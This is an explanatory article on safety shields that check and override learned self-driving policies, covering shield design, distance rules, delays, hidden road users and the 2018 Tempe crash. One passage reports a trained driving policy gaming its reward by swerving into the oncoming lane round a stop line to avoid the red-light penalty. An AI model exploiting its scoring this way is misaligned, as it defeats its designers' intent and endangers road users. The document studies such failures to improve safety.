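# Safety shields for learned driving policies when unforeseen events occur on real roads

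## What a shield is and what counts as an irregular event

A safety shield is a separate component in an automated vehicle that checks every action the driving software proposes and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to harm. The name comes from computer scientists who work on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. Control engineers use the term "safety filter", which *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines as a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions where necessary to prevent catastrophic failures.

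A shield identifies dangerous actions using a shield model, which is a simplified description of the car, the other road users and the sensors. Any guarantee about the shield holds only within that model. An irregular event is something on the road or in the car that the model leaves out or gets wrong, such as a patch of ice, a child behind a van or glare in a camera.

### Why training alone gives no guarantee

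The software under the shield is a learned driving policy, a neural network that turns what the car senses into a planned path or a control command. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a command that sets the car's forward and sideways acceleration for the next second. Developers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They use recorded driving, or trial and error (reinforcement learning) in a simulator, where a scoring formula adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions.

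The network learns to score well, which is not quite the same as learning to drive well. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, with dozens of simulated vehicles sharing the streets. One policy gathered the equivalent of 57 years of driving, and its score dropped whenever it crossed a stop line on a red light. The researchers then tested it in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, and examined 110 of its red-light violations. Most occurred because the two simulators differ on what counts as running a light. In about 16% of them, though, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the stop line. This avoids the training penalty because the stop line on the researchers' map spans only the lane that enters the junction.

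A better penalty would close that loophole, but it would only discourage bad actions. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy trained with penalties may still choose an unsafe action after it has stopped experimenting and takes the actions it has learned are best.

Learned driving models do even worse in unfamiliar situations. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested seven recent models in the CARLA simulator on 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a single change that the models had not met in training. The share of routes that the models completed successfully was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones. PlanT 2.0, a planner that received the exact position of every object from the simulator, scored 100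 on a route with a construction site, but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. The changed routes were drivable, since a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data, which the researchers had extended to handle the new situations, completed 95% of them. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, but a policy that recognises roadworks by their cones would probably do no better on a real street.

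### Two places to attach a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described two ways to connect a shield to a learned policy. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the shield checks the policy's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the policy were about to hold its speed towards a stopped van, for example, a pre-shield would already have limited its choices to different strengths of braking, while a post-shield would override the decision and apply the brakes.

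Pre-shielding lets the policy choose the most comfortable of the safe options, but it works only if the policy can accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Post-shielding works with almost any policy, and its drawbacks appear mainly in training. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that overwriting actions can slow exploration, and that it can also obscure the link between an action and its reward unless the trainer credits the reward to the action the car carried out. In both arrangements, the designer wants what Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference, which means the shield forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety.

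### Working backwards from the collision

A shield has to rule out every state from which a collision has become unavoidable, as well as the collision itself. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

The method for finding those states treats driving as a game. The car picks an action, and the environment (other drivers, pedestrians, wind) responds in the most harmful way the model allows. The algorithm starts by marking the collision states. It then marks every state in which, whatever the car does, some response from the environment leads to a marked state. It repeats this step until no new states are marked. The unmarked states form the safe set, from which the car can still avoid a collision whatever the model allows others to do. The shield permits exactly the actions that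 keep the car in this set.

A simple example shows how the passes work. A car drives towards a wall along a row of cells, and at each step it can keep its speed or change it by one cell per step. If the car is one cell from the wall at speed two, it hits the wall even if it slows to one, so the first pass marks that state. If it is three cells away at speed three, slowing to two puts it one cell from the wall at speed two, which the first pass marked. The second pass therefore marks this state too, although the crash is still two steps away. If the car is four cells away at speed three, it can slow to two, then to one, then stop with a cell to spare. No pass marks that state, so it belongs to the safe set.

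Koenighofer and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery drone that shared a grid of city blocks with a second drone, which they modelled as trying to collide with it. The shielded drone never collided, during or after training, and it learned its route in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone needed. This result depends on the model being conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues state this condition for all such shields, and a designer can make sure it holds in a grid world.

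### Accepting a small risk

In nearly every driving situation, some response from the environment could cause harm. Sensors occasionally fail, and a driver may swerve for no reason. If the model allows all such events, the safe set may be empty. Probabilistic shields address this by assigning each response a probability and tolerating a small risk.

Koenighofer and colleagues define such a shield by a threshold ε and a horizon of h steps. For each action, the shield computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps, assuming the car drives as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the action if this probability is at most ε. The computation again runs backwards. Let p(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s with h steps to go. It equals 1 in a collision state and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. Otherwise, the shield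 averages p(s′, h − 1) over the possible next states s′ for each available action, weighting each state by its probability, and takes the smallest average. The horizon has to be finite because an event with a fixed nonzero chance at each step will eventually happen.

In a second drone experiment, wind had a 5% probability of pushing the drone off course, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With the zero-risk shield (ε = 0), the drone took a long detour round a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and scored higher than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

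Shield designs differ in what they compare an action's risk with. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) blocks an action if its probability of harm exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set amount, so the safest action is always allowed. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed threshold and, when no action meets it, allows only actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one.

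The shield applies the threshold ε afresh at every step and ignores the risks already taken, so ε is not the chance of a crash on a trip. A policy that takes the full permitted risk without crashing can take it again. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that this problem has no perfect fix. In their example, the system enters one of two branches with equal probability. Each branch offers a harmless action and one that always ends badly, and the limit on total risk is one half. A policy that takes the bad action in only one branch respects the limit, so a shield that never interferes needlessly must allow the bad action in either branch. It will then also allow a policy that takes the bad action in both, which always ends badly. Because the shield sees only the branch it is in, it must either block some acceptable policies or allow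 some unacceptable ones.

### A distance rule for real roads

The best-known shield model for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It replaces the search through states with formulas from school physics. The central one gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the vehicle in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

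Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car starts to brake, and a is its maximum acceleration during that delay. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at c at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b or harder once the response time has passed, until the gap is safe again. If it always does so, and the front car never brakes harder than c or rolls backwards, the rear car cannot hit the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to the distance rules.

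For a stationary obstacle, w is zero, so the last term is zero too. As an example, suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during its response time.

| Response time | Braking | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 6.3 m | 14.1 m | 20.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 6.3 m | 28.2 m | 34.4 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 13.0 m | 16.3 m | 29.3 m |

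A shield can do exactly what its model requires and still fail to stop the car in time if the model's assumptions are wrong. Suppose the shield assumes the values in the top row and steps in at 20.3 m. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it reaches the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If the brakes are fine but the response takes a full second, the car reaches it at more than 10 m/s.

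RSS also guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, provided that others keep to reasonable assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues modelled it on the duty of care in tort law. For instance, a car may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, which may be a fair way to assign blame but does not protect the pedestrian.

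### What irregular events break

An event is irregular if the shield's model doesn't allow for it, so a child running out from between parked cars is irregular for some shields and ordinary for others. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions that safety models for automated driving should make. An amendment of May 2026 extends it to further scenarios and road users (IEEE, 2026). IEEE describes the content as a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour, so it doesn't cover unforeseeable behaviour. Sorting irregular events by the part of the shield's reasoning that they break is useful because the remedies differ.

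Many events violate a shield's assumptions about how vehicles move. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists events that could invalidate the RSS distance rule. A lead car can stop faster than its brakes would allow because a boulder has fallen in front of it, or slide backwards down an icy hill. The road can freeze suddenly, or a lorry can spill its cargo. The car's own brakes can fade from heat or get wet in a puddle. Another car can cut in and leave a gap that was never safe. In all these cases, the shield detects the relevant objects but assumes incorrect limits on how they move.

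Other events involve objects or rules that the shield's model lacks. Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked a road with a wall, usually one with a full-size picture of a road on it, and the scores of the four best driving policies in their test fell from near perfect to zero. When an ordinary car instead of an emergency vehicle took the right of way from the test car, two of the policies collided more often, apparently because only emergency vehicles had done this in their training. These policies had no shields. But a shield that works from a fixed list of object types and priority rules can have the same gaps. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not protect against it. Wider safety margins do not help in such cases, because the shield keeps the car away only from things in its model.

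A shield can guarantee that the car never enters a state labelled "collision", but not that the vision system has labelled the scene correctly. In one *Fail2Drive* run, the laser scanner's data clearly showed an obstacle in the lane, but the model's detector missed it. Measurements can also arrive late, which has the same effect in the distance rule as a longer response time (the next section describes a shield designed for such delays). The worst arrangement is for the shield and the policy to rely on the same detector, because a single error then disables both (a common-cause failure).

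A shield also needs a fallback manoeuvre to replace the action it has blocked. This is usually braking, sometimes pulling over or calling a remote worker. The model is built on the assumption that the fallback works and leaves everyone safe, but brakes can fail during the emergency stop, and a successful stop can leave the problem unresolved. Sisask and colleagues saw their policy pull out to pass a vehicle while another came the other way. Both cars braked in time but then stood facing each other, because neither had any way to resolve the standoff. This lowers the score slightly in a simulator, but on a real street it may block an ambulance.

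Finally, there may be no safe action left. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by others on a busy highway. It cannot ensure that none of them hits it, and it could avoid ever being in that position only by staying in the car park. A car may also have no safe action when someone appears too close ahead. At 12 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², a car needs 12 m to stop even if it reacts instantly, so it cannot stop before reaching a pedestrian who steps out 8 m ahead. The shield can then only choose the least bad action, such as braking to soften the impact, and it needs a separate rule for that choice because the safe set does not provide one.

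One event can do several of these things at once. Black ice changes how the car ahead moves, weakens the braking that the fallback relies on, and may be invisible to the cameras.

### Why a shield cannot simply assume the worst

A more pessimistic model, with weaker brakes, slower responses and a hidden child behind every parked car, would cover more of these events but could sharply reduce how much traffic a road can carry. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars driving one behind the other at 25 m/s (90 km/h), varying how hard each could brake. If both have good grip, with the rear car braking at 0.6 g or better and the front car at no more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, the rear car needs a gap of about 40 m. If the rear car may be on ice while the front car has excellent grip, it needs 727 m. A shield that always assumed the icy case would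 let one car through each lane about every half minute, even on a dry summer day.

Guarding against hidden pedestrians is no easier. Koopman and colleagues note that a car that treated every parked vehicle as if it hid a child about to jump out would cause constant gridlock. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about their own parameters. If the front car might brake infinitely hard, their rule requires the rear car to treat all moving traffic as stationary. At 30 m/s, even with strong brakes and no delay, that means a gap of 45 m, more than many drivers keep on a motorway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would have regulators set the parameters at reasonable values, so regulators would then have to choose the compromise.

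Designers tune the shield to ordinary conditions because otherwise the car would hardly move, but this leaves it exposed to the events that matter most. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to drive, into many small pieces, each with its own limits and its own proof. On flat dry tarmac the car would use the short gaps. Near a bridge in freezing weather it would switch to the limits for ice before any ice was in sight, and if a ball rolled into the street it would slow to a crawl. Adaptive shields, which change their model or their limits while driving, take the idea further. Each proof holds within its own piece, but somebody still has to show that the car will recognize in time which piece it is in.

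## A shield for pedestrians and crossing cars, tested in driving simulators

Even when a shield's model fits the road, its measurements are slightly out of date, because sensors take time to capture a scene and software takes time to find the pedestrians in it. The shields described so far treat the latest measurement as the present state of the road. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and connected their shields to a car in CARLA. They describe this as the first use of shields in a realistic driving simulator. In *Towards Responsible AI*, his doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, Cano Córdoba (2025) extended the theory and added a different kind of shield for automated parking.

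### Choosing an action from old information

Suppose the delay is half a second. The newest image shows a pedestrian at the kerb, and the car has coasted since then. If the pedestrian is still on the pavement, an ordinary shield would let the car accelerate, coast or brake. If the pedestrian has stepped out, it would allow only braking. Because the pedestrian's current position is unknown, a delay-resilient shield permits only the actions that are safe in both cases, so the car brakes.

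Longer delays need more bookkeeping, because the car has also been moving. With a delay of d steps, the shield knows the state s from d steps ago and the actions the car has taken since, a₁ to a_d, with the oldest first. Write A_d(s; a₁, …, a_d) for the set of actions that are safe now. The algorithm, which Cano Córdoba adapted from earlier work on games with delays, builds this set from the solution for a delay one step shorter:

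A_d(s; a₁, …, a_d) = ⋂ A_{d−1}(s′; a₂, …, a_d)

Here s′ stands for every state that could have followed s after the car took action a₁, whatever the other road users did. The ⋂ means that an action is allowed only if it belongs to all of the sets. The calculation starts from the ordinary shield, which has no delay, and then works through delays of one step, two steps and so on. If no action is allowed for some combination, the car must never reach that position, so the algorithm goes back and forbids the action that would have led there. The car also needs a safe way to start, since it drives without observations until the first one arrives.

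The shield has to store the car's past actions because they narrow down where the car could be. If a car can gain or lose 2 m/s every second and the shield has no record of the car's last 1.5 seconds of actions, it has to allow for a 6 m/s range of speeds. Cano Córdoba proved that if the car starts r steps away from leaving the safe set, the shield must store at least d − r + 1 actions.

When the shield blocks an action, it must choose a replacement, and some safe actions lead to more trouble later than others. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two ways to score the states an action may lead to. "Robustness" is the fewest steps to an unsafe state, and "controllability" is the longest delay under which the state would still be safe. The shield picks the action with the best average score over all the states the car might be in. In tests, the two scores usually led to the same choice of action,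 although Cano Córdoba proved that they can differ by any amount.

He measured how this caution affected performance in a simple grid world, where a robot collected treasures while a simulated child chased it. With a shield that maximised robustness, the robot collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps when there was no delay, and 26.8 when observations arrived three steps late. Interventions rose from about 91 to 122.

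### Crossing cars and pedestrians in CARLA

In the CARLA tests, Cano Córdoba and colleagues used the simulator's built-in driving program rather than a neural network, and altered it to drive more recklessly. This makes little difference to the test because the shield checks only the proposed action. The shield's model used half-second time steps and three actions: accelerate, brake and coast.

In the first scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The shield controlled one car and had to prevent a collision however the other accelerated or braked. The model represented each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 m, up to 100 m, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, up to 20 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million combinations. Each step of delay triples the number of possible histories because there are three possible actions, so a three-step delay would produce about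 31 million cases without the algorithm's pruning.

The researchers deliberately overstated how fast cars accelerate and understated how hard they brake. In their model, cars brake at only 2 m/s², so a car needs the full 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. They also classified any state in which both cars were equally far from the crossing as unsafe. This rule prevents the cars from arriving together, but it also excludes harmless positions, such as both cars being 80 m away.

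With no delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it stepped in earlier and switched on and off several times during one approach, because it prepared for bad behaviour by the other car that often didn't happen. The cars never collided in the tests, which the researchers describe only as several safety-critical scenarios with different positions and speeds.

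In the second scenario, the car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. The model assumed that a pedestrian could move at most 1 m in any direction per step, or 2 m/s. A state was unsafe if the car was moving faster than 2 m/s, was less than 5 m from a pedestrian, and was further from the crosswalk than the pedestrian was. The shield again braked earlier as the delay grew, and the car never entered an unsafe state. This is a slightly weaker result than "no collisions", because a car moving at 2 m/s or less could hit a pedestrian without entering an unsafe state.

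The table shows how far a pedestrian could move before the shield registered the movement, and how long a desktop computer took to compute each shield. The third column is for a child running at 3 m/s, an example explained in the next part.

| Delay | Movement the shield allows for | Distance a child runs at 3 m/s | Computing time, pedestrian shield | Computing time, crossing-car shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
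| None | 0 m | 0 m | 0.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 1.5 m | 9 s | 13 s |
| 1 s | 2 m | 3 m | 34 s | 48 s |
| 1.5 s | 3 m | 4.5 m | 119 s | 167 s |

These times are short enough for the shield to be computed in a workshop before the car sets off, but would be too long if the car had to recompute it because the road had just iced over.

In the pedestrian tests, the car also occasionally reached states for which the shield had no safe action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding. A car that brakes from 3 m/s at 2 m/s² covers 1.25 m in half a second, but a grid with 2 m spacing can only record 0 m or 2 m. After a few steps, the simulated car may no longer be where the model predicts. None of these states led to an unsafe one in the tests, probably because the car could brake harder than it did in the model. Cano Córdoba expects a finer grid to make these errors negligible.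 For the crossing cars, however, halving the spacing of both distance and speed would give about fifteen times as many states, before accounting for delay.

### A child who runs faster than the model allows

A finer grid reduces rounding errors, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about how people move. Suppose a child runs at 3 m/s and the shield's information is 1.5 seconds old. The shield allows for three steps of 1 m, so it checks every position within 3 m of where the sensors last detected the child. The child may already have run 4.5 m, which is 1.5 m beyond the area the shield checks.

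The error then grows while the car brakes. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s and the shield intervenes at the last moment its model permits. Braking at 2 m/s², the car takes 3 seconds to slow to 2 m/s. If the child runs towards the car throughout the 1.5-second delay and the 3 seconds of braking, the child covers 4.5 m more than the model allows. The shield was built to keep 5 m between them until the car had slowed to 2 m/s, but only 0.5 m may be left.

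On a dry road the car would probably do better, since real brakes can slow it much faster than the assumed 2 m/s². The extra braking would then make up for the optimistic assumptions about pedestrians. But the proof doesn't cover this, and on ice the car may not be able to brake any harder than assumed.

A limit of 1.5 m per step would cover this child, but the shield would then have to treat everyone as a possible runner. After a 1.5-second delay, it would allow for 4.5 m of movement even by people waiting at the kerb. If the information is 2 seconds old instead of the assumed 1.5, even a pedestrian who keeps to the model's speed limit may be a metre outside the area.

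### One shield per pedestrian in a car park

Worst-case reasoning is especially hard to use in a car park, where people constantly walk close to moving cars. For this setting, Cano Córdoba built a probabilistic shield, which tolerates a small risk, as part of the European research project FOCETA. It was a post-shield for a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning to follow a planned path through the car park. The shield could override the accelerator and brake, but not the steering.

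The shield's probabilities for the car came from a detailed computer model of a vehicle called the Simrod. Cano Córdoba ran the model 100 times for each combination of seven pedal settings and eleven speeds, and used the share of runs that produced a given change in speed as the probability of that change.

He used three pedestrian models, one each for elderly people, adults and children. At each step, the model draws a pedestrian's speed along each of two axes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation is 1 m/s for elderly people, 2 m/s for adults and 3 m/s for children, so modelled children move most erratically. The shield therefore depends on the perception software to tell a child from an adult.

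These simulated pedestrians have no momentum. Someone who moves left in one step is just as likely to move right in the next, so the model predicts that people will jitter about near where they started. A real child running in a straight line at 3 m/s covers 9 m in 3 seconds. With the half-second steps used in the CARLA tests, the children's model gives less than a 1% chance of getting that far in that direction. Such a run is possible in the model, but so improbable that the shield may allow actions that risk hitting the child. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that pedestrians with momentum would be more realistic, but argues that pedestrians' low speeds make the problem less serious.

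The shield allows an action if the best achievable chance of avoiding a collision afterwards is at least λ times the chance after the safest action. With λ = 0.9, if the safest action has a 99% chance of avoiding a collision, any action with at least an 89.1% chance passes. The shield therefore accepts riskier actions when the situation is already dangerous. If the safest action has only a 50% chance, an action with a 45% chance passes.

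A single model of the car and everyone nearby would be enormous, so the system creates a separate shield for each pedestrian close to the car. Each shield lists the actions it allows, and the car may take only an action that is on every list. But the lists may have no action in common, which leaves the shield's behaviour undefined. For example, one shield might permit only braking because someone is standing ahead, while another permits only accelerating because someone is running towards the spot where the car would stop. Cano Córdoba never saw this in his experiments and explains that braking hard is usually safe at low speed, wherever the pedestrians are. That argument is reasonable for a car park but would be much weaker on a fast road with traffic behind.

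Separate shields can fail even when their lists overlap, because each shield assumes that the car can later do whatever is best for the one pedestrian that shield covers. For example, two shields might both permit coasting now, one because the car could still brake and the other because it could still accelerate, but the car cannot do both. The risks also add up to nearly 5% if five shields each allow a 1% chance of a collision and the risks are independent.

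### Comparison with an emergency brake

Cano Córdoba tested the parking shield in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator, against an automatic emergency brake that reacts only to the expected time until a collision. He generated 20 scenes with random pedestrian positions and movements, and ran each for 20 seconds with the emergency brake alone, the shield alone, and both together. When both were triggered, the emergency brake took priority. The table gives averages ± standard deviations.

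| Measure | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 ± 1.00 | 3.95 ± 0.86 | 4.07 ± 0.96 |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% ± 11 | 8% ± 8 | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.49 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.27 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 ± 4.9 | 14.2 ± 4.4 | 12.8 ± 5.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.49 ± 0.21 | 0.44 ± 0.18 | 0.36 ± 0.20 |
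| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 ± 0.80 | 0.93 ± 0.86 | 0.65 ± 0.65 |
| Time to collision (s) | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 4.4 ± 1.6 | 4.0 ± 2.0 |

The shield on its own gave the smoothest ride. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes and a common measure of discomfort, was about a third lower than with the emergency brake, and the car kept roughly the same distance from pedestrians. But the results varied a lot from scene to scene. If the runs are independent, the difference in jerk is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance, and the difference in acceleration is about two standard errors. The clearest effect is that adding the shield more than halved the time the emergency brake was active. The combination also used the brake pedal most and left the car furthest from its goal, which Cano Córdoba takes as a sign that it may be too cautious.

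The comparison provides more evidence about comfort than about safety. Cano Córdoba designed the scenes so that a collision would happen unless the shield or the emergency brake acted, but he does not report how many collisions occurred. The distances show that the shield drove more smoothly without getting much closer to people on average, but not how it would handle a pedestrian unlike those in its model.

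### Road users the sensors cannot see

A delayed observation still concerns someone the sensors have detected, but if a building hides a car in a side street, the shield has no observation of it at all. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) explains that a shield that avoids only detected obstacles may let a robot reach a position where no available control input can prevent a collision once a hidden obstacle appears. The shield therefore has to account for road users who could be hidden, even if none are there.

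Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, tested a shield with a learned driving policy at junctions partly hidden by buildings. The policy chose among six levels of acceleration. When another road user had priority and the car was about to run out of room to stop, the shield replaced the chosen action with emergency braking at 7 m/s². The system also placed an imaginary car at the start of the nearest hidden area and assumed it was standing still but might pull away as fast as possible. During training, the policy lost points whenever the shield had to brake harder than the policy had chosen to, which discouraged it from relying on the shield.

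Haritz and colleagues tested six drivers in 1,000 runs on randomly generated roads, with 30 to 120 other cars and as many pedestrians. They report collisions divided by average speed, so the counts here are their figures multiplied by those speeds. A rule-based driver without the shield had about 121 collisions, and one that crept forward at blind junctions had about 51. The two learned policies with the shield had two collisions and one collision.

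Most of this improvement seems to come from the shield and the description of the road it uses. A third shielded driver, which accelerated to 50 km/h and then held its speed, had only about three collisions. The best learned policy's collision rate was 61.5% lower, but that is the difference between one collision and three. Haritz and colleagues say that simulated cars caused the few collisions involving the learned policies. The comparison did not include a learned policy without the shield.

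A moving hidden car can be more dangerous than a stationary one, which Haritz and colleagues call the worst case. From a standstill 10 m before the point where the paths cross, a car accelerating at 3 m/s² needs about 2.6 seconds to get there, while a car already doing 50 km/h needs 0.7 seconds. Another weakness is that the shield, as published, applies only while the self-driving car can still stop in time. If someone appears too late for that, the policy stays in control, even though hard braking would make the impact less severe.

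Other methods track hidden road users more carefully. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, work out step by step where someone could still be hiding, given what the car has observed so far. Their planner prepares both for someone appearing and for the view turning out to be clear, so the car can drive less cautiously while keeping the guarantee. They demonstrated it in one simulated scenario. The method in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) instead keeps the risk from hidden road users within a set tolerance. Both methods depend on the designer's assumptions about how hidden people might move, and a child who runs faster than assumed is as much of a problem when hidden as when in plain view.

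### Undefined behaviour outside the model

Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the real world may depart from the shield's model, because the model was inaccurate or the surroundings have changed. The shield then has to react to situations that its calculation treated as unreachable, and in his current approach "the shield's behaviour is undefined in these situations". He also says the method is not ready for use in today's technology.

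The software still has to send a command to the pedals. Depending on its code, the car may carry out the policy's action, repeat the last correction or brake hard, and the proof covers none of these. The method also has no rule for detecting that the model has failed, even when the evidence is clear. For example, sensors may detect a child moving 1.5 m in one step, which is impossible under the model. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, however, that observation reaches the shield only when the child has been running for 2 seconds and has covered 6 m.

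## Two collisions with pedestrians: Tempe in 2018 and Santa Monica in 2026

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, and the car's software made no provision for such a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

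The car had no mathematically proven shield, but three other safeguards could have stopped it if its planned path was dangerous: emergency logic in Uber's software, Volvo's factory-installed automatic brakes, and a safety driver.

### From first detection to impact

The car was driving itself at about 44 mph on a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead. The table shows how the software classified her from then on.

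| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
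| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. That left only the current position, which gives no speed or direction, so each change erased the evidence that the pedestrian was walking across the road towards the car's lane.

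Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her measured movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object. The pedestrian was walking to the right, so 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

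### The delay built in to suppress false alarms

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. They defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration greater than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. When one arose, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the driver that the delay had begun.

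The car then braked if it could still avoid the collision within the same two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. But an emergency was by definition a situation that the car could not resolve within those limits, and a second later the car would be even closer to the other person. It would therefore never brake hard for a real emergency unless that person had moved out of the way. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

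When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. A rough calculation suggests that even without the one-second delay, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph under the 5 m/s³ limit, and at a little over 20 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later. To stop completely within its original limits, the car needed about 42 m, so it had to start braking roughly two seconds before reaching her. The sensors had detected her more than three seconds before then.

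Uber had reason to fear false alarms because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not say that false alarms caused these crashes. Uber's remedy was flawed because it delayed only the hardest braking, which a car needs when it has the least time left. A car could instead brake moderately while it checks whether the hazard is real, and release the brakes if it is not.

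### Two more protections that were not working

Volvo's own system could warn a driver and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever the car drove itself, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only slightly before Uber's software registered an emergency. The car missed her in 17 of the variations, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which Volvo had designed the system to protect pedestrians (43 mph). But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated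 the scene on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

The remaining protection was the safety driver, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking in time to avoid her. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. It had also installed cameras to film the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

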